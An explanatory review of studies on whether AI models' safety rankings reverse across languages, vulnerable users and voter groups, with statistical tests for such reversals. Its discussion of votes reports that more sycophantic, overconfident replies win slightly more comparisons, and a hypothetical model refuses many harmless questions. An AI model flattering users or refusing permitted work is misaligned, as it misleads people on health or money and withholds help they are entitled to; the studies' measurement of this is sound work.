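A model that doesn't understand a Javanese request may fail to give harmful help and so look safe. To check for this in the Grok family, Zhang and colleagues used another model to flag replies that showed incomprehension. It flagged about 2% of replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined. After the researchers removed these replies and the requests that the provider had blocked, the unsafe rate was 22.3% in English and between 12.5% and 16.1% in the other three languages.

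Translation errors are also an unlikely explanation. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. But poor translations tended to make models look slightly less safe outside English, probably because a bad translation can turn a harmful request into an innocent one, which the model then answers and the judge marks as unsafe. Better translations would therefore probably widen the gap between English and the other languages.

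Two authors graded 300 replies and agreed with the GPT-5.2 judge's safe/unsafe verdict on 93% and 97% of them. Native speakers helped with three languages, and the authors used Google Translate for the other non-English replies. They also read 300 cases from the configurations that were least safe in English and report the same pattern of detailed help in English and a short refusal in the other language.

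Another weakness is that some of the requests may be harmless. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as benign or mostly harmless. A model that answers these in English and refuses them in Bengali may look less safe in English without being more dangerous there. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the English result. The requests may work best in English because they were written in it, but that would not explain why the model families differ.

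### Does this make models trade places?

A reversal in the order of languages does not by itself change the order of models. Zhang and colleagues' equation from the previous section shows what else is needed. In it, a configuration's safety in a language is the sum of two terms: θ, its safety in English, and δ, how much its safety changes in that language. The other terms are the same for any two configurations that answer the same request in the same language. If A is safer than B in English, B overtakes it in language L only if

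δ_BL − δ_AL > θ_A − θ_B

The Grok configurations that don't reason first have an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations. Outside English, they gain on other models, but most start too far behind to overtake many.

The fitted values allow a rough estimate of how common reversals should be. Across configurations, the standard deviation is 0.70 for θ and 0.38 for δ. If both are normally distributed and independent, about 16% of pairs would trade places between English and any given other language. Most of these pairs would be close in both languages, because the sizes of their two gaps add up to their difference in δ, which is usually small.

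Grok 4 Fast with reasoning and GPT-4o mini are one pair of models that probably trade places across languages. Their overall unsafe rates are close, at about 5.3% to 6.1% for Grok and 6.0% to 6.6% for GPT-4o mini, depending on the settings. Two models with the same overall rate must either match in every language or each be safer in at least one. Every Grok configuration was least safe in English, while no GPT configuration was least safe in English on this dataset.

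Such a pair is easier to find than to confirm. At unsafe rates near 6%, the standard error of the difference between two models in one language could be as large as 1.9 percentage points. The two-group test would then require gaps of more than 3 points between the models in each language, in opposite directions. Unsafe rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 regraded its replies. Zhang and colleagues show the rates for all configurations and languages in a heat map but do not test any pair of models for a reversal.

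### Llama and Olmo

A more recent study, *How I Aligned Your Model*, includes a pair of models with large gaps in both directions. To build multilingual prompts, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) removed the harmful terms from English requests, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with harmful terms in the target language. In a "localised" version, they used people, groups or events from the local culture. They extended 200 requests from the HarmBench collection to 60 languages and 500 from WildGuard to 44.

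| Prompts | Olmo 3.1 32B, unsafe | Llama 3.3 70B, unsafe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, original English | 0.0% | 13.0% | −13.0 |
| HarmBench, translated | 13.7% | 5.3% | +8.4 |
| HarmBench, localised | 11.9% | 2.6% | +9.3 |
| WildGuard, original English | 2.8% | 6.7% | −3.9 |
| WildGuard, translated | 10.7% | 5.6% | +5.1 |
| WildGuard, localised | 10.8% | 4.5% | +6.3 |

On the English HarmBench requests, Llama gave 26 unsafe replies and Olmo gave none, a difference far larger than chance would explain. The translated result is harder to judge because one request appears in dozens of languages. A cautious approach is to count all versions of a request as one observation and assume that the two models never fail on the same request. The translated difference is then still 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the two-group test gives a p-value of about 0.003. The same calculation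 for WildGuard gives about 0.002.

The main comparison covers eight models, or 28 pairs. Eight pairs change order between original English and translated prompts on HarmBench, and five do on WildGuard. Someone who picked Llama and Olmo out of the HarmBench results would have to correct for having searched all 28 pairs, but could then test that one pair on WildGuard without a correction. Even if they tested all eight pairs that changed order on HarmBench, the threshold for each p-value would be 0.006, and the p-value for Llama and Olmo is below it.

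Another reversal appeared on HarmBench but not on WildGuard. On HarmBench, Olmo was safer than Gemma 4 31B on the original English requests (0% unsafe against 6.5%) but less safe on the translated ones (13.7% against 4.2%). This reversal is clearly significant by the same cautious test. On WildGuard, Gemma was safer on both the English and the translated prompts. HarmBench requests are direct, whereas many WildGuard prompts place the request inside an adversarial story, so a reversal between languages can depend on the kind of request.

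The translated prompts also differ from the English ones in more than language. The English column uses the original requests, while the translations contain new harmful terms and sometimes new phrasing. If a developer had trained a model on the original wording, the model would do unusually well in the English column. A cleaner test would compare the translations with English prompts that were also refilled with new terms. Neuwinger and colleagues used one main judge model, but their headline results kept the same direction when two judges from another model family scored a sample of 5,000 replies.

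There is therefore good evidence that Llama and Olmo trade places between these two sets of prompts, but it is less certain that language alone is the cause. The reversal matters in practice if users' requests resemble the test prompts. On the HarmBench figures, Olmo has the lower overall unsafe rate as long as translated prompts make up less than about 61% of the mix.

### A reversal between English and Spanish

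In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models that accept both text and images. They wrote 363 adversarial scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and had native speakers translate them into Mexican Spanish. Nine Americans rated the English replies and nine Mexican Spanish speakers rated the Spanish ones. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as unsafe.

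| Model | Unsafe ratings, US English | Unsafe ratings, Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |

Pixtral was 19.3 points less safe than Qwen in English but 3.6 points safer in Spanish. GPT-5 and Claude also swapped places, but their gap in Spanish was only 0.2 points, which is too small to count as evidence of a reversal.

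Pixtral is clearly less safe than Qwen in English, but it is less certain that Qwen is less safe than Pixtral in Spanish. Ford and colleagues report that Qwen's odds of a higher harm rating in Spanish were 1.29 times Pixtral's (95% credible interval 1.19 to 1.39). Their analysis accounts for some scenarios being more dangerous in general and some raters being stricter in general, but not for a scenario that works especially well against one of the models. It can therefore count nine ratings of one reply almost as nine separate pieces of evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

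The Spanish half is borderline. Each model gave 726 Spanish replies. If each reply's ratings count as one observation and the two models' results are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, slightly too small for the two-group test. The real standard error could be smaller, because both models received the same prompts and the raters did not always agree, or larger, because every scenario appears twice.

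(The paper gives an odds ratio of 0.70 for Qwen against Pixtral in English, and prints the same figure in a table that appears to cover both languages. Both labels can hardly be right if the Spanish ratio is 1.29. The percentages above do not depend on it.)

Different raters judged the two languages, so their standards may have differed. Ford and colleagues reply that a generally more lenient Spanish panel would have lowered every model's rate, but Qwen's rose. This is a good argument against uniform leniency, but the Spanish panel could still have been more lenient about the particular kinds of harm in Pixtral's replies. Having each panel also grade translations of the replies the other panel judged would help settle this.

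The type of attack may explain the reversal. Role-play attacks were much less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks with a harmful image were more effective. Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training on English text, but they could not test this directly because they had access only to the models' outputs. Even if the reversal is real, it would rarely change an overall ranking. With these rates, Pixtral has the higher overall rate unless Spanish makes up more than 84% of the mix.

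### Twelve South Asian languages

Both of those comparisons set English against other languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (*IndicSafe*, 2026) instead compared ten models across 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. They wrote 500 prompts about topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

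The prompts received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time, but complete agreement among 12 labels is a strict standard. If every reply had an independent 84% chance of getting its prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree about 12% of the time. Each model also gave only one reply per prompt in each language, so some of the disagreement is random variation.

Their table of models by language gives the share of replies labelled safe, and at least two models must trade places in it. Cohere's Command A and GPT-4o mini have nearly the same average, 59.2% and 58.5%, but Command A's share varies far more between languages (a standard deviation of 14 points against 5.5). If Command A were ahead in all 12 languages by an average of only 0.7 points, the standard deviations could differ by no more than about 2 points. They differ by about 8.5, so each model must be ahead in at least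 one language.

A reply that isn't labelled safe may be a refusal or merely unclear, so this is not necessarily a reversal in unsafe rates. In Odia, 38% of Command A's replies were ambiguous, twice its average, so some of its drop in safe share probably reflects weak Odia rather than harmful content. GPT-4o mini ranks slightly above Llama 3.1 on safe share (58.5% against 56.9%), but its unsafe rate is almost three times as high (20.7% against 7.6%).

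A companion table gives refusals by model and language. Subtracting safe replies and refusals from the total leaves unsafe and ambiguous replies combined, so the two tables can't show whether the models' ranking by unsafe rate reverses between languages. Judge error adds further doubt. In a check of 400 replies, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the judge had labelled 33 unsafe replies safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. Agreement with human annotators was also weaker in Nepali (kappa 0.57) than in Hindi (0.69).

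### One reply, different users

Unlike language, a user's age or health often isn't visible in the prompt. Two people can receive the same reply and face different risks from it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied this with questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability that accounted for money, health, social support and access to help.

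In the first experiment, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 24 questions in each field without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7 (7 is safest), once without a user profile and again with each relevant profile.

One question asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommended regular weighing and eating a little less, which is reasonable advice for most people. For one profile, a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, the same advice could trigger a relapse. The reply mentioned eating disorders only in a general warning at the end. The judge rated the reply 5 without the profile and 2 or 3 with it.

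A judge who knows nothing about the user must give a given reply the same score whoever receives it. The score difference between two models is then the same in every user group, however many replies the testers collect. Such a test cannot detect any interaction between model and user group, so it can't show which users a reply endangers.

| Field and user's vulnerability | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
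|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, no profile | 5.04 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Finance, low | 5.76 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Finance, medium | 4.90 | 4.65 | 4.36 |
| Finance, high | 3.22 | 3.04 | 2.86 |
| Health, no profile | 5.08 | 5.06 | 4.98 |
| Health, low | 5.36 | 5.33 | 5.12 |
| Health, medium | 4.54 | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| Health, high | 3.03 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

For highly vulnerable users, scores fell from about 5 to about 3 once the judge saw the user's profile. The drop was similar for all three models. GPT-5 ranked first, Gemini second and Claude third in every row, so there is no sign of a reversal.

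The eight matching rows are weaker evidence of a consistent order than they may seem, partly because the four finance rows are based on the same finance replies and the four health rows on the same health replies. The 95% intervals for highly vulnerable users extend about 0.2 points on either side, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in those rows, so a small reversal could have gone undetected. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against experts'. If o3 scores GPT-5, a model from the same company, too high by a similar amount in every row, the observed order could be wrong throughout and still look stable.

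In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each prompt so that the models could adapt their replies to that person. For highly vulnerable users with financial questions, five facts cut the gap between the scores with and without a profile from 1.88 to 0.71 points for Gemini, from 1.86 to 0.75 for GPT-5 and from 1.74 to 0.89 for Claude. The corresponding gaps for health questions remained at 1.3 to 1.4 points. The models' ranking could change between user groups if some models use such facts better than others, but these figures do not show whether it did, because each gap compares two scores for the same model.

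The vulnerability levels also combine too many traits to isolate the effects of age or mental health. A teenager recovering from anorexia and a 42-year-old gig worker with credit card debt are both highly vulnerable, but they need protection from different advice. A model could be safer for one and less safe for the other, and the average for the level would not show this difference.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark built around user profiles like these. Its example is a question about how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous. The answer may be useful safety information for most people but could harm someone with depression. The paper tests 18 models and concludes that current models fail to meet user-specific safety standards, although prompting them to reason step by step helped. This finding concerns how well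 models in general adapt to a user, not how two models compare for the same user.

### Users and targets are different groups

Some safety tests report results by the ethnicity, religion or disability of the people targeted in the prompts, not of the users. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) wrote 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, each trying to make a model produce hateful content about one of 16 minority groups, and ran them on 14 models. Within a single model, the share of attacks resisted differed by up to 42% depending on the group targeted.

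The groups in MiJaBench are the targets of abuse. The person who sends an abusive prompt about disabled people need not be disabled, and the people it harms may never use the model. If model A resists more abusive prompts about Muslims and model B resists more about disabled people, the interaction is qualitative and the same tests apply. But a disabled user could not use the result to work out which model gives them safer replies. It would matter more to someone running a public forum, where the model's output could reach the people it describes.

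The 42% figure compares groups within a model, and the prompts for different groups come from different examples of hate speech. Some of the gap could therefore reflect harsher or subtler prompts for some groups. Comparing two models within one target group avoids this problem because both models get the same prompts. Brito and colleagues released every reply with its target group and verdict, so anyone can check whether the models' ranking reverses between groups.

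## Do people in different groups rank the models differently?

People of different ages and nationalities seem to rank AI models differently when they vote for the one they prefer. Rankings differ more between age groups than between ethnic or political groups, and they may differ even more between languages. But these votes rarely establish that two particular models reverse order from one group to another, and they provide little evidence about safety.

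### A study of 22 groups

The main evidence on demographic groups comes from HUMAINE, a project of the research recruitment company Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, describes how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 AI models. Each participant chose a topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and then overall.

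The 22 groups are three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in Britain. One person could take part as a member of several groups. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only five to seven on average for each of the 378 pairs of models, although an algorithm favoured the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes.

With so few votes per pair, the rankings have to come from a statistical model. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a strength and predicts every comparison from the difference between two strengths. Davidson's version of it allows ties. In HUMAINE, the advantage of model i over model j for a particular participant is

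η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j)/√3

where θ_i is model i's general strength and u_i is the sum of three adjustments to it, one each for the participant's age, ethnic and political group. The three possible outcomes then have the probabilities

P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, and ν is larger for qualities on which people often declare ties. Two models trade places between groups if η changes sign.

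HUMAINE estimates these adjustments by partial pooling. Under its starting assumptions, a typical age adjustment changes the expected result between two evenly matched models by two or three percentage points.

The sample contains similar numbers of people from large and small groups, so Petrova and colleagues reweight it to match census data. A model's strength in the whole population is

θ_i + (Σ w_a u_i,a + Σ w_e u_i,e + Σ w_p u_i,p)/√3

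where w_a, w_e and w_p are the population shares of each age, ethnic and political group. From these strengths they calculate how many points each model would win if it played the other 27 once each, with half a point for a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

### Does age change the ranking?

On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places when users were grouped by age, 1.5 by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older users in both countries, so the estimated order of these two models reverses between the youngest and oldest Americans.

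Chance alone would change some ranks. But the groups are similar in size, so chance should affect the three traits about equally. The extra movement across age groups is therefore probably at least partly real.

Whether any given pair of models reverses is less certain. In a group with 2,000 comparisons, each model takes part in about 143, so its raw share of points has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The gap between two models has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and a lead would have to exceed about 9 points to pass one half of the two-group test. Pooling reduces these errors, but Magistral's overall score was barely distinguishable from those of Grok 3 and Grok 4, so its fall in rank among older users could reflect only a small change in score.

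Petrova and colleagues do not test whether any pair of models swaps rank between groups. In an appendix, they examine interactions between traits, but only in how often people declared a tie. For example, they check whether older Republicans declared more ties than their age and party would separately predict. These interactions accounted for 7% to 41% of the variation in tie rates between American groups and 29% to 50% in Britain. Some of the British groups were tiny, and one, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations. At that size, a tie rate of about 11% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so noise probably explains some of the variation.

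The main statistical model leaves out such combinations and adds the three adjustments together. If an AI model appealed to young Conservatives far more than its appeal to young people and to Conservatives separately would suggest, HUMAINE's rankings would mostly not show it.

### How can a 1% effect move a model four places?

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update from June 2026, covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes. It reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. It also reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in Britain, while Claude Opus and GPT chat models rank three to four places lower.

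These findings measure different things. Prolific based the 1% on how much participants wrote in their comments and on their style of judging, such as whether the overall winner also won on each separate quality, not on which model they chose. Prolific adds that nobody could predict one person's vote from their age or country, but that a slight preference, averaged over thousands of people, can still move a model several places in the ranking.

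Suppose a model wins 52% of its comparisons in the US and 48% in Britain, with equal numbers of votes from each. The voter's country then explains only 0.16% of the variance in the model's wins and losses. But if neighboring models in the middle of the leaderboard are one percentage point apart in win rate, and the other models do equally well in both countries, this model ranks four places higher in the US than in Britain.

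Even a real reversal like this can be very hard to confirm. Suppose model A beats model B in 52% of direct comparisons in the US and loses 52% of them in Britain. The two-group test needs about 5,200 votes on that pair in each country for 80% power. HUMAINE averages about 40 decisive votes per pair, with both countries combined. The Bradley–Terry model also estimates how a pair compares using each model's results against other opponents. A pattern shared by several DeepSeek models is also more convincing than a shift in one. But Prolific gives no confidence intervals for the gaps between countries.

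A smaller study of marketing ideas found a similar pattern. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), Australians and Britons tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans preferred OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. But the models were nearly tied, and the best would usually win at most 57% of comparisons with the worst. Unlike HUMAINE, the study found no significant change in the ranking by age or gender.

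Prolific found much larger differences between styles of judging. For the pairs of models with the most votes, one model's share of wins changed by 25 to 40 percentage points depending on whether voters thought the winner was better at everything, better at some things or worse at something. But Prolific works out the style from the ratings, so a tester could not use it to define user groups before scoring.

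Prolific sells access to research participants, and its *Beyond Technical Evals* recommends HUMAINE to AI labs, so it has a commercial interest in developers believing that a representative sample matters. Its finding that demographics explain so little runs against that interest, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

### Do language groups disagree?

A larger collection of votes comes from Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena's public data include the language of each prompt but not the voter's age or background. The May 2026 analysis that proposed small portfolios of models used about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It argues that voters largely agree about the models within a language group but disagree across groups.

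Part of the argument is that nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancel out. If a vote for model A over model B cancels one for B over A, two thirds of votes cancel when the more popular model wins two of every three. That would happen even if every language group had the same two-to-one preference, so cancellation alone does not show that groups disagree.

The analysis also describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 53% between them. Its table of scores contradicts this. The first model scores 268 points above the fiftieth, which gives it a win probability of 66% by the analysis's conversion formula, or 82% on the usual Elo scale.

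The evidence from separate language rankings is more relevant. Grok 4 is third in the global ranking but last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. This difference probably rests on few votes, because Grok 4 was on the site for only about two of the fourteen weeks that the data cover. It came out on 9 July 2025, and the data end on 25 July.

Scores within language groups were also spread about a hundred times as widely as the global scores. The explanation given in the analysis is agreement within groups, but small samples could produce the same result. Unless an analyst limits the scores, the Bradley–Terry model gives an infinite score to an AI model that wins every comparison, and a model with only two or three votes in a language will often win them all. The global scores span about 280 points. If they spanned a hundred times that, the top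 model would be practically certain to beat the bottom one every time, and real voters are unlikely to be that consistent.

A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking, which is about two votes per model. Even if 50 voters tossed coins to choose between random pairs of the 52 models, some ranking would typically agree with more than 40 of their votes. This is because few of the votes would form loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and votes without loops always fit some ranking perfectly.

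The analysts scored each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so the score cannot separate real agreement from overfitting. However, rankings for combinations of language and task predicted more one-sided results than rankings for random groups or for groups defined by the hour of the vote. If the random groups were equally small, this is evidence that language and task matter, because overfitting would affect both kinds of group. It still doesn't show how well the group rankings would predict new votes.

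In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals in the same release of Arena data, using 23 models and the four most common languages. The table shows the five pairs with the highest "reversal rates", with the number of comparisons in each language in brackets.

| First model, second model | Languages that preferred the first | Languages that preferred the second | Reversal rate |
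|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) | 41.9% |
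| Qwen3 30B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

The reversal rate is the chance that two comparisons drawn at random come from languages where different models won. For the first pair it is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 46.7%. It cannot exceed 50%. The rate weights each language by its number of comparisons and ignores the margin, so winning a language by one vote counts as much as winning it unanimously.

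Khalaf and colleagues do not test the pairs for significance, and chance could easily produce a list like this. If voters chose at random, the winner in English would differ from the winner in all three other languages in one pair out of eight, or about 32 of the 253 pairs. For the first pair in the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash would have to win at least 22 of the 32 comparisons in Chinese, Polish and Russian to pass its half of the two-group test, assuming no ties.

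A model's rank can differ more between studies than between any of these groups. Magistral Medium was just behind the two leaders in HUMAINE but last of 52 models in the global Arena ranking. HUMAINE paid participants in two countries to vote after a conversation of several turns, whereas Arena's voters were volunteers from around the world who used their own prompts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar voting site run by the French government, warns that the site's rankings are only indicative because they depend on who votes and what they ask.

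### Do portfolios of models show that groups differ?

The May 2026 analysis first looks for a set of rankings, which it then uses to choose its portfolio of models. A set covers a vote if at least one of its rankings gives the model that won the vote a high enough probability of winning, such as 65%. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking alone covered 21%.

High coverage does not show that the five rankings represent five kinds of user, because it is easy to achieve. Any ranking and its exact reverse together agree with every possible vote. With five random rankings, the chance that at least one agrees with a given vote is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%. Random rankings with widely spread scores, like those from very small groups, would also meet the probability threshold.

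The selected rankings fit this explanation. At the 65% threshold, one of the analysis's two algorithms chose rankings from Thai votes, Dutch prompts that call for creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions that require specialist knowledge. It chose none from English, which has by far the most votes.

The analysts then used the rankings to build portfolios of AI models. With a stricter threshold of 80%, six models cover 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the algorithm, compared with 21% for the six highest-ranked models overall. But each vote compares only two models, so the analysts had to infer from the group rankings whether the voter would have liked any of the other 50. Errors in those rankings therefore carry over to the portfolios.

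Khalaf and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested a similar idea on votes they had not used for fitting. They studied lotteries, which assign each model a probability and pick one at random. The standard lottery, fitted to all the Arena votes together, always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro. They designed their robust lottery to maximize its lowest win rate across language groups, and it mixes Gemini 2.5 Pro with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

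They held back a fifth of the votes for testing. On those test votes, the robust lottery improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly reduced it in the best-served ones. It also overfitted less than the standard lottery. Its overall win rate was about 2 percentage points lower on the test votes than on the votes used for fitting, compared with 6 points lower for the standard lottery.

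Khalaf and colleagues prove that if one model beat every rival in every language, the robust lottery would always pick that model. The lottery instead mixed models, so no model beat every rival in every language in the data. This could be due to chance in languages with few votes, but the improvement on new votes suggests that some of the differences between languages are real. Neither result identifies which pairs of models reverse.

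### Is the preferred model the safer one?

The rank shifts in HUMAINE are in overall preference. On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. At that rate, a group with 2,000 comparisons has about 700 decisive judgements on this metric, or fewer than two per pair of models, which is far too few to detect a reversal.

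Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that people can't judge safety from this kind of conversation. The second explanation probably accounts for many of the ties. Participants chose their own topics, and 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, on subjects such as health, sport, technology and cooking. Most such conversations give a model little chance to do anything dangerous. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised tests instead, for example on sensitive topics or high-stakes advice.

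The decisive judgements are also hard to interpret. The question covers reliability, transparency and ethical conduct as well as safety, so a participant might choose the model that seemed more accurate. In its 2026 update, Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance across the five ratings, which suggests that people who like a model tend to rate it highly on everything. But the ratings are not interchangeable, since Magistral ranked second for how smoothly it interacts and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

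People may also prefer the less safe reply. Prolific used a language model to score how sycophantic each reply was. After Prolific adjusted for the overall strength of the two AI models, a reply one standard deviation more sycophantic won about 53% of otherwise even comparisons. Replies that expressed appropriate uncertainty won slightly less than half. These effects are small, but they favour flattery and overconfidence, which can be harmful in advice about health or money.

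A model that firmly refuses dangerous requests could lose votes for doing so. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively when a model refused a request outright and least negatively when it partly complied. The type of response explained 22% of the variance in their ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%.

As a result, groups can prefer different models even when the same model is safer for all of them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper on rankings for users with different tastes, notes that some people value safety and caution while others want creativity or brevity. If model A is more cautious than model B with everyone, the first group may vote for A and the second for B, although A is safer for both. Groups can also prefer the same model when different models are safer for them. Like most other users, a teenager with an eating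 disorder may prefer the model that gives the more detailed diet plan, even though that model is less safe for the teenager.

To find a safety reversal, testers have to ask about harm directly and use conversations in which harm is possible. This takes a lot of work. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), between 60 and 104 people from the United States and India rated each of 1,340 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They rated each conversation on 16 to 24 aspects of safety, completing more than 80,000 questionnaires in total. The effects of ethnicity, gender and age on their ratings depended on one another. The study compared raters instead of AI models, but testers could use the same design to compare two models' replies to the same prompts.

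## When is evidence of a reversal strong enough to act on?

A statistically significant reversal means that neither of two models is safer for everyone. Whether an operator should act on it also depends on how much harm a change would prevent and what drawbacks the change would have.

### What is a change worth?

In the running example, model A is safer than model B for adults by 2 points and less safe for teenagers by 6. An operator who uses A for everyone could move the teenagers to B. The benefit is the group's share of the replies times the size of the reversed difference:

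w_g × |d_g| = 10% × 6 points = 0.6 points

Moving teenagers from model A to model B would prevent 6 unsafe replies per 1,000 overall, and 60 per 1,000 among teenagers. If A's unsafe rate for teenagers were 6.2% instead of 12%, the ranking would still reverse, but moving them would prevent only one unsafe reply per 5,000 overall.

The benefit is smaller if the operator can't reliably tell the groups apart. Suppose an age check recognises 80% of teenagers and mistakes 10% of adults for teenagers. Moving the recognised teenagers to B gives a benefit of 0.48 points, but moving the misclassified adults takes away 0.18. The net benefit is 0.30 points, half of what a perfect age check would give.

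An interaction without a reversal can also justify a change if one model costs more or refuses more legitimate requests. Suppose B's rate of unsafe replies is lower than A's by 0.5 percentage points for adults and 5 points for teenagers, but B refuses many more harmless questions. If an operator will accept those extra refusals only when B prevents at least one unsafe reply in 100, it should give B to teenagers and A to adults, even though B is safer for both.

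### A test for the benefits of personalizing

Li and Brunskill, in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (July 2026), test whether this kind of benefit exists. They define ψ as the average outcome under the best rule for matching interventions to people, minus the average outcome under the best single intervention. The null hypothesis is ψ = 0. For two models and a fixed set of user groups,

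ψ = the smaller of Σ w_g d_g over groups where d_g > 0 and Σ w_g |d_g| over groups where d_g < 0

The first sum is the improvement over using A everywhere, and the second is the improvement over using B everywhere. The smaller sum is zero exactly when there is no reversal, so in this case the null hypothesis is the same as the Gail–Simon test's.

Nobody knows the best rule or the best single intervention in advance. An analyst who chooses both from the data and then measures ψ on the same data will usually overstate it, for the same reason that a leaderboard overstates its winner's score. Li and Brunskill therefore separate choosing the rule and intervention from measuring ψ.

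1. Divide the data at random into six parts.
2. Use three parts to learn a matching rule and the best single intervention, and two parts to predict outcomes.
3. Estimate the rule's advantage on the remaining part.
4. Rotate the parts until each has served once for step 3, repeat everything with 100 random divisions, and average the results.

The test statistic is the average estimate divided by its standard error, and the test rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic exceeds 1.96. Step 2 needs predicted outcomes because each person in a typical trial receives only one intervention. If both models answer every prompt, testers can compare the replies directly instead.

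Compared with a test for sign changes, this one also estimates the size of the benefit, and it can handle more than two models and many user traits at once. Li and Brunskill tried it on 10,214 participants in a trial of an American job training programme, after altering the wages of those aged 18 and 19 so that training harmed them. The estimated benefit of assigning training by age was $10.10 a week, with a standard error of $2.77. (The paper calls the ±2.77 a confidence interval, but its z-statistic of 3.6 shows that it is one standard error.)

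In the worked example with 200 teenage conversations per model, an analyst who knew the right rule in advance would estimate a benefit of 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.285. The z-score is 2.11, the same as in the comparison among teenagers alone, so the test adds no evidence. The 95% interval for the benefit is wide, from about 0.4 to 12 fewer unsafe replies per 1,000.

Li and Brunskill's guarantee against false positives assumes that one intervention is clearly best on average, which is not true of two tied models. In their simulations, the test still found the benefit in at least 95 of 100 datasets when two interventions were equal on average but had opposite effects in two halves of the population. The result can also depend on which kinds of rule the analyst allows. In a trial of depression treatments, one kind of rule gave a significant benefit and another did not.

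A more basic limitation is that ψ averages over all users. If teenagers made up 1% of users instead of 10%, the benefit would fall to 0.06 points, though each teenager would face the same risk. An operator should therefore look at the benefit within the group as well as the overall figure.

### Who has to prove what?

Suppose an operator wants to replace B with A. One policy is to approve A unless the data prove that it is worse for some group. A stricter policy is to approve A only if the data prove that it is not worse by more than a set margin in any group. Statisticians call the second kind of proof non-inferiority. For a margin of δ, each group must satisfy

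d_g + 1.645 × s_g < δ

where d_g is the observed difference and s_g is its standard error.

The two policies can lead to opposite decisions on the same data. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) works through a case in which a new model is worse than the old one by four times the margin, and the standard error is twice the margin. The first policy releases the new model 56% of the time, and the second releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

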